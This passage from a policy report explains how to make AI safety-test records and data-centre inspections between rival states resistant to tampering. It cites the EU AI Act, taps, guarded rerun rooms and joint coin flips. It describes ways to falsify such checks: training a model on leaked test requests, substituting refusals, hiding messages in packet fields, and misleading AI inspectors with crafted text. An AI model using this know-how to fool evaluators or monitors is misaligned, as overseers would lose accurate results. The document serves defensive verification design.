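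Bicakci points out that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains its own list of approved hashes, and would prefer a regulator or standards body to keep the list. The paper is a proposal and reports no measurements.

### What the law requires

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes, and help monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

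The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, though other laws can change the period. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same duty for organisations that use the systems. Providers must give the authorities access to the logs in an inquiry, according to datenschutz notizen.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment effective 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The official text on EUR-Lex also exempts systems that are on the market before those dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Even without such changes, systems intended for public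 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Two technical standards for these logs were still drafts in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

The three articles don't require an independent holder, a hash chain or a second record. A provider can comply with a log that it writes, stores and could rewrite. Such a log would score 1 out of 3 for evidence on the audit scale described earlier. The articles also don't cover the records of a safety evaluation before release. Anyone who wants stronger records has to ask for them in a contract.

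### Three holders of one record

Suppose a developer, an evaluator and a public body share the record of one test:

- The developer holds the model and signs every answer it sends.
- The evaluator writes the 100 requests and the grading code, sends the requests through its own gateway and keeps the signed answers.
- The public body runs the log. It dates the commitments, numbers every start and regrades all 100 answers with the committed code. The developer then lends it the weights, and it replays 20 answers of its choice.

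Each gives the others signed receipts for what it has received, and the final count needs all three signatures.

| Corrupt | What they can falsify |
|---|---|
| Developer | A few answers, by sending refusals in place of harmful replies. If it replaces five, the replay misses them 32% of the time |
| Evaluator | The difficulty of the test, by choosing unusually easy or hard requests |
| Public body | Its own report, by claiming replays it never did. It can also delay the result |
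| Developer and evaluator | Any count they like. The developer gets the requests early and trains the model to refuse them, and every replay then matches |
| Developer and public body | Any count they like. The developer replaces as many answers as it needs to, and the public body reports that the replays matched |
| Evaluator and public body | The difficulty of the test and the report on the replays, but not the answers or the count, which need the developer's signature |

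The evaluator and the public body can do more harm together than the last row suggests. If they publish 7 failures instead of 12, an honest developer would refuse to sign, but in practice the developer has a strong incentive to accept the error. Publishing the answers after the test would let other people count the failures. In every row that includes the developer, the developer can still sell a different model afterwards.

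Three changes would make the record harder to falsify. The public body can replay all 100 answers instead of 20, which leaves a developer acting alone almost no chance of inserting false refusals undetected. A university can repeat the replays, so that the developer and the public body can't invent the outcome together. The public body can also write 50 of the requests itself, keep them from the evaluator until the run, and publish the count for those 50 separately. If the developer and the evaluator have rehearsed the other 50, the model will do well on those but still fail about six of the public body's requests.

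## Checking data-centre use between parties who distrust each other's hardware

The developer, the evaluator and the public body can buy computers they all trust, and a court can enforce their contract. Rival states can't count on either. Suppose two of them agree to deploy only models that fail at most 10 of 100 dangerous requests. One state has an older model that fails 7 and a newer one that fails 12. It declares the older model and secretly serves the newer one.

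The state that owns the data centre is the prover, and the state that inspects it is the verifier. If both have data centres, each takes both roles. The verifier can't accept an attestation from the prover's chips, because the prover could have altered them, but using the verifier's chips instead would be unacceptable to the prover if they could read its models and send out data without restriction.

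Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposes a way to inspect a data centre without any chip that both sides trust. It assumes that the prover is a government working with all its companies to hide violations, and that the verifier is a similar alliance that wants to steal the prover's models, code and data. Both are assumed to be covert adversaries, meaning they cheat only if they expect to avoid being caught.

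### Four goals and six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They argue that a verifier must confirm four things:

- The declared models and outputs came from the declared computations.
- The declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test.
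- The known data centres did no undeclared work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

Secretly serving the newer model violates the first of these, because the replies didn't come from the declared model.

The same paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four goals:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of what they run | The verifier may not trust the chips' makers |
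| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data that passes between chips | Tapping every link would require redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Devices measure power use and other physical signs, and trusted computers rerun samples of the work | The measurements are only approximate |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | They depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
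| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The six layers form fewer than six trust domains, although Baker and colleagues call them largely independent. The taps and the sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they collect, so an attacker who corrupts those computers defeats both layers. A government can weaken the last three layers together by limiting a violation to a few loyal people. That is difficult today because building a large model involves many people (the paper counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini), but it will become easier as AI takes over more of the work.

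### One record from the cable to the verdict

Cankaya's design relies mainly on network taps and reruns. It records evidence of every computation, because coarse totals, such as how much computing a data centre did, wouldn't reveal that the prover had switched models. Suppose a customer sends the prover's data centre a question and the newer model answers it:

1. A tap on the cable copies the reply as part of a stream that also includes other customers' traffic, file transfers and maintenance commands.
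2. The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets, without working out what the packets contain. The group with this reply gets a hash that begins 7902.
3. The tap sends the hash to both states, and each notes when it arrived.
4. The prover computes the same hash from its own copy of the traffic, to check that the tap is sending hashes and nothing else.
5. The prover keeps the plaintext, meaning the readable traffic. It also writes a manifest, which says that hash 7902 belongs to a reply from the older model and gives the settings needed to repeat the run exactly.

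Nothing readable has left the data centre, and the prover can no longer change the record. Months later, the verifier picks hash 7902 at random:

6. The verifier sends the hash over a one-way link into a guarded room inside the prover's data centre.
7. The room contains at least three small, separate groups of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. The prover gives all of them the plaintext, the manifest entry and the older model.
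8. Each computer hashes the plaintext and compares the result with 7902. It then reruns the request on the older model and checks whether the work complied with the agreement.
9. If all three reach the same verdict, it leaves the room, and both states receive a copy. For a compliant record, the message might contain only the hash.

In this case the plaintext matches the hash, but the older model gives a different reply, so the manifest is probably false.

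The check can fail in three ways, which Cankaya treats differently. If the plaintext is missing or doesn't match the hash, the prover has failed. If the rerun gives a different reply, the manifest may be false or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. If the three computers disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the room and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

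### What one corrupt computer can do

| Failure | Corrupt computers needed |
|---|---|
| A false verdict leaves the room | All three |
| No verdict leaves the room | One |
| The plaintext leaves the room | One, if it also gets past the output controls and the guards |

For integrity, the room is an anytrust system with an extra advantage, because each state knows it can rely on its own computer. If the prover and the third party collude to report that the older model produced the reply, the output of the verifier's computer won't match theirs.

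The third computer helps mainly when the other two disagree, because it gives other countries some evidence of which is wrong. Without it, they would have only the two states' competing claims. But adding it also puts the prover's secrets on another machine that the prover doesn't control.

All three computers need independently sourced parts and little shared code, because a flaw common to all of them could let a false verdict through. Such independence is possible when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a particular model produced a reply. It is harder when the rule bans a use, such as running a covert influence campaign, and someone has to judge what a reply was for. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could do this. If each computer uses a different model as its inspector, they will often disagree about borderline cases and block the verdict. If all three use the same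 model, they will share its weaknesses, and text written to mislead it will mislead all three.

All three computers in the design hold the readable data, because secret sharing would be far too slow for a large model. The prover therefore relies on controlling everything that leaves the room, and the controls have to be very strict because even a few leaked bits could matter. The room may need only three server racks, so it is easier to guard than a whole data centre.

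Even a blocked verdict can leak information to the verifier. The verifier's computer could contain a hidden instruction to disagree whenever the plaintext mentions a certain project. The verdict would then be blocked, and the verifier would know that the project exists. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance how many faults they will accept before becoming suspicious.

The prover can abuse the same allowance. Suppose ten unexplained faults are allowed a year and the verifier checks 3,000 records. A prover that breaks the rules on 0.1% of records can expect three of them to be sampled, and could make its own computer return a mismatched result each time while staying within the allowance. The remedy is to repeat every failed check on repaired or replaced machines, because a false record will fail again whereas a real fault should disappear.

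### Watching each other's devices through glass

The tap on the cable creates the same problem, because the verifier relies on it to hash everything and the prover worries that it will send out more than hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that sits on the link between the data centre and the outside world and deals with both concerns.

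Cankaya advises the two sides against trying to build a chip that they both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. According to one review from that field, there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

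The gateway uses optical splitters instead. A simple splitter consists of glass fibres fused together, so that light entering through one leaves through two. It contains no software or electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope or take one away at random for laboratory tests. A hash passes through two of them on its way out:

1. The verifier's processor hashes the traffic and sends the hash along a fibre as light.
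2. A splitter gives the prover a copy, which it compares with its own calculation.
3. The prover's forwarding device turns the light into an electrical signal and sends it on as new light, on a fixed schedule. This removes any message that the verifier's processor has hidden in the timing or the light itself.
4. Another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's processor, which checks that the prover hasn't changed the hash.

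If either side's device misbehaves, the other side can detect it without trusting the device. The prover can still block the hashes altogether, but the verifier will notice that they have stopped.

A similar separation works inside the guarded room. To rerun a large model quickly, the verifier may need AI chips that it doesn't fully trust. Cankaya pairs them with a much simpler computer, which gives the chips the inputs but not the prover's claimed reply. The simple computer then compares the chips' result with that reply. Corrupt chips can't repeat the claimed reply, because they haven't received it.

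### Tossing a coin that neither side controls

Hashing records the content of the traffic, but every packet also carries technical numbers that the sender can choose freely. The prover could use them to send hidden messages out of the data centre, so the gateway overwrites them. The new numbers have to be random, because an outsider who can predict some of them can hijack a connection. This rules out generating them by a fixed rule, which would be easy to check. But whichever side chose the random numbers could use them to send hidden messages.

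Cankaya and colleagues have the two sides choose them together by a joint coin flip. Here is how it works for a number with four bits:

1. The prover picks 1011 at random, and the verifier picks 0110. Each publishes a commitment to its number.
2. Once both commitments are public, each side reveals its number, and the other checks it against the commitment.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. The result is 1101.

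One honest side is enough to make the result random. Suppose the prover cheats by always picking 1011. The result is 1101 only if the verifier picks 0110, and 0000 only if the verifier picks 1011. Each of the 16 possible results likewise comes from exactly one of the verifier's 16 choices. If the verifier chooses at random, all 16 results are equally likely, whatever the prover does. Without the commitments, the side that went second could see the other's number and choose its own to get the result it wanted.

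This guarantee holds only if both sides reveal their numbers. As in the earlier coin toss over an audit, whoever reveals last can refuse if they dislike the result. Both sides can see a refusal, so they can discard the whole batch and count the refusal against the agreed number of faults. The gateway prepares its random numbers in bulk and uses them in order, so the coin flips don't slow the traffic. Each side can check through its own splitter that the gateway used the right number in each packet.

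### What a clean sample rules out

The verifier can check only a tiny share of the records. Cankaya gives the example of a data centre with 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. The example uses cryptographic proofs, which Cankaya hopes will one day replace the guarded room. With zkLLM, a system from 2024, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 replies a day from a 13-billion-parameter model. If all of them pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

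Even 0.028% of 17 billion requests is about 4.8 million. One day's sample would expose a prover that had switched most of its customers to the newer model, but it could easily miss a small secret programme. A continuing violation is much more likely to be caught. If one request in a million breaks the rules, a day's checks have about a 1% chance of including a violation, while a year's checks have about a 98% chance. The prover also has to keep the plaintext, so the verifier can recheck old records when it has better software for recognising violations.

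The newer proof system FlashProve handles about 43 times as many tokens a second as zkLLM, though on a newer GPU. Besides speed, another obstacle to replacing the guarded room is that these systems calculate with whole numbers, so the proved reply may differ from the one the tap hashed. Cankaya describes reproducing the chips' rounding inside a proof as an open problem.

Until someone solves it, the three computers have to rerun the sampled work. Computers without the prover's type of chip would need an emulator. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating AI chips takes around 10,000 times as much computing as the original work, and considered it practical only on a very small scale. Cankaya replies that the tolerable slowdown depends mainly on how many records the verifier samples. If the verifier samples one request in 1.6 million, as in the example, emulation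 at that rate would add about 0.6% to the data centre's computing for each of the three computers.

### Malfunction or cheating

A verifier can't tell from a failed check alone what caused it. The cause could be a secret model, a bug in the inspection software or a cosmic ray that changed a bit in memory. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The verifier can't safely accept every excuse or punish every mismatch. Cankaya compares punishing every mismatch to the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

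A wrongly recorded setting, such as the number of requests in a batch, is a much more likely innocent cause of a failed check than a random memory error. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of such memory errors, which found up to one and up to 30 per billion device-hours. At those rates, 200,000 devices would have at most about 53 errors a year. If each affected a single request, the chance that a sample of one in every 1.6 million requests included any of them would be well under one in 10,000. Processors can miscalculate too, but a prover that blames cosmic rays twice in a year is almost certainly wrong or lying. If a setting was recorded wrongly, the prover can correct the entry and let the computers try again, although the two sides should limit how many corrections it gets.

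Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence:

1. Ask the prover to explain. Arms-control agreements have used permanent commissions of experts for this.
2. Investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by checking many more of its records.
3. Let more information than usual out of the guarded room, or allow selected people to inspect the records themselves.
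4. In extreme cases, demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation.

The enforcing states could also impose a partial penalty for an ambiguous violation, so that a prover can't split a serious violation into a series of small, ambiguous ones.

These steps give the two sides time to gather evidence, but set no point at which to stop. The third also requires the prover to give up some secrecy, so a dishonest verifier has a reason to cause faults and then demand a closer look. Cankaya wants a procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice, but doesn't specify its details. Without one, two states could agree on every technical fact about a mismatch and still disagree about what it means.

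With refereed delegation, a simple referee could identify the faulty computer when the three disagree, because all three are supposed to produce identical numbers. This wouldn't show whether someone had caused the fault on purpose.

### What it would cost and what is missing

Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that produces 200 million tokens a second, and assume the most wasteful case, where it sends and hashes every token separately. The verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year, and the prover 1,260 petabytes of plaintext. The prover's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

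Hashing each token separately would also be insecure. A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could hash a standard message for each one and look up the prover's replies. Using one hash for every 100 packets prevents this and reduces the verifier's storage to about 2 petabytes.

Other fields already use this kind of equipment, such as the German stock exchange, which records trading with dozens of similar taps. A single reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could do all the hashing for the data centre in the example, using roughly 13% of the chip's circuits. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

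When the design was published, nobody had tested the complete gateway in hardware. The designers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that higher speed. The designers expect some information to leak through the gateway, mostly because the verifier can't yet reproduce every AI output exactly. Reproducing outputs more accurately would reduce the leakage.

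The gateway makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre without a record, but it doesn't stop the work itself. It is effective only if the monitored cables are the only way out, which guards and inspectors have to ensure. Other practical questions are still open, including how to install and power the taps without giving either side a chance to tamper. The design also suits inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model by itself, so the taps only need to cover the group's outside links. A large training run can involve the whole data centre, and monitoring it may require taps on much busier internal links.

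One reader of the working paper objected that the two sides would still need a trusted way to track chips, because a government and its companies could build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. The author agreed that this was very important, but left it out of the design as more a political problem than a technical one. The objection is serious because a state could pass every check at its declared sites and train the forbidden model somewhere else.

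Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, though chips already in use would be hard to trace. Satellite images, whistleblowers and spies could also help find hidden sites. None of these methods depends on the taps or the guarded room, so they can still work if the technical checks fail.

### Why not let the chips attest to their own work?

If AI chips could reliably sign a record of everything they ran, the verifier would need neither taps nor reruns. Baker and colleagues consider this the most precise of the six layers, because other methods have to infer from outside what the chips did. The two approaches require trust in very different things:

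| | Attestation by the AI chips | Taps and a guarded room |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The chips' designers, factories and signing keys | Its own computers, inspected glass parts and the guards |
| Chips already in use | May need replacing | Can stay |
| Discovery of a serious flaw | Often permanent in existing chips | The two sides replace a small number of devices |
| Hidden data centres | Specially designed chips could refuse to work there | No protection |

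For rival states, the first row is decisive. A chip that attests to its own work is a single trust domain, and one of the rivals, or a company under its control, may have designed or made it. A state also has unlimited physical access to its own data centres, which the attacks on trusted execution environments described earlier require. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100 GPUs, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

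Verification that depends on new chips would take years to introduce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed to verify treaties are the least mature. One is a tamper-resistant counter built into each chip to measure how much computing the chip does. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough data centres have the new chips.

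Ansari also argues that hardware for treaties needs to reveal tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, but doesn't need to make it impossible. By that standard, chip features could still be useful as an additional layer, because a cheating state would also have to forge an attestation without anyone noticing.

### What governments have agreed so far

At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but these steps fall far short of inspecting each other's data centres. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as voluntary confidence-building steps and points out that neither includes any means of verification or enforcement.

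In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Cankaya's design would be of limited help in checking such a promise, because it could show which model recommended a target but not whether an officer thought about the recommendation before approving it. Military data centres are also likely to be the last places to admit foreign inspectors.

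*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries to examine what they could verify together. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

The incident channel could still create some of the institutions that verification needs. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on, and probably assign technical staff. Those staff could test a gateway without waiting for a treaty. Cankaya and colleagues say that a small demonstration needs only one server to run a model, one gateway and one server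 to check the results. If the model is public, neither country has to reveal any secrets.
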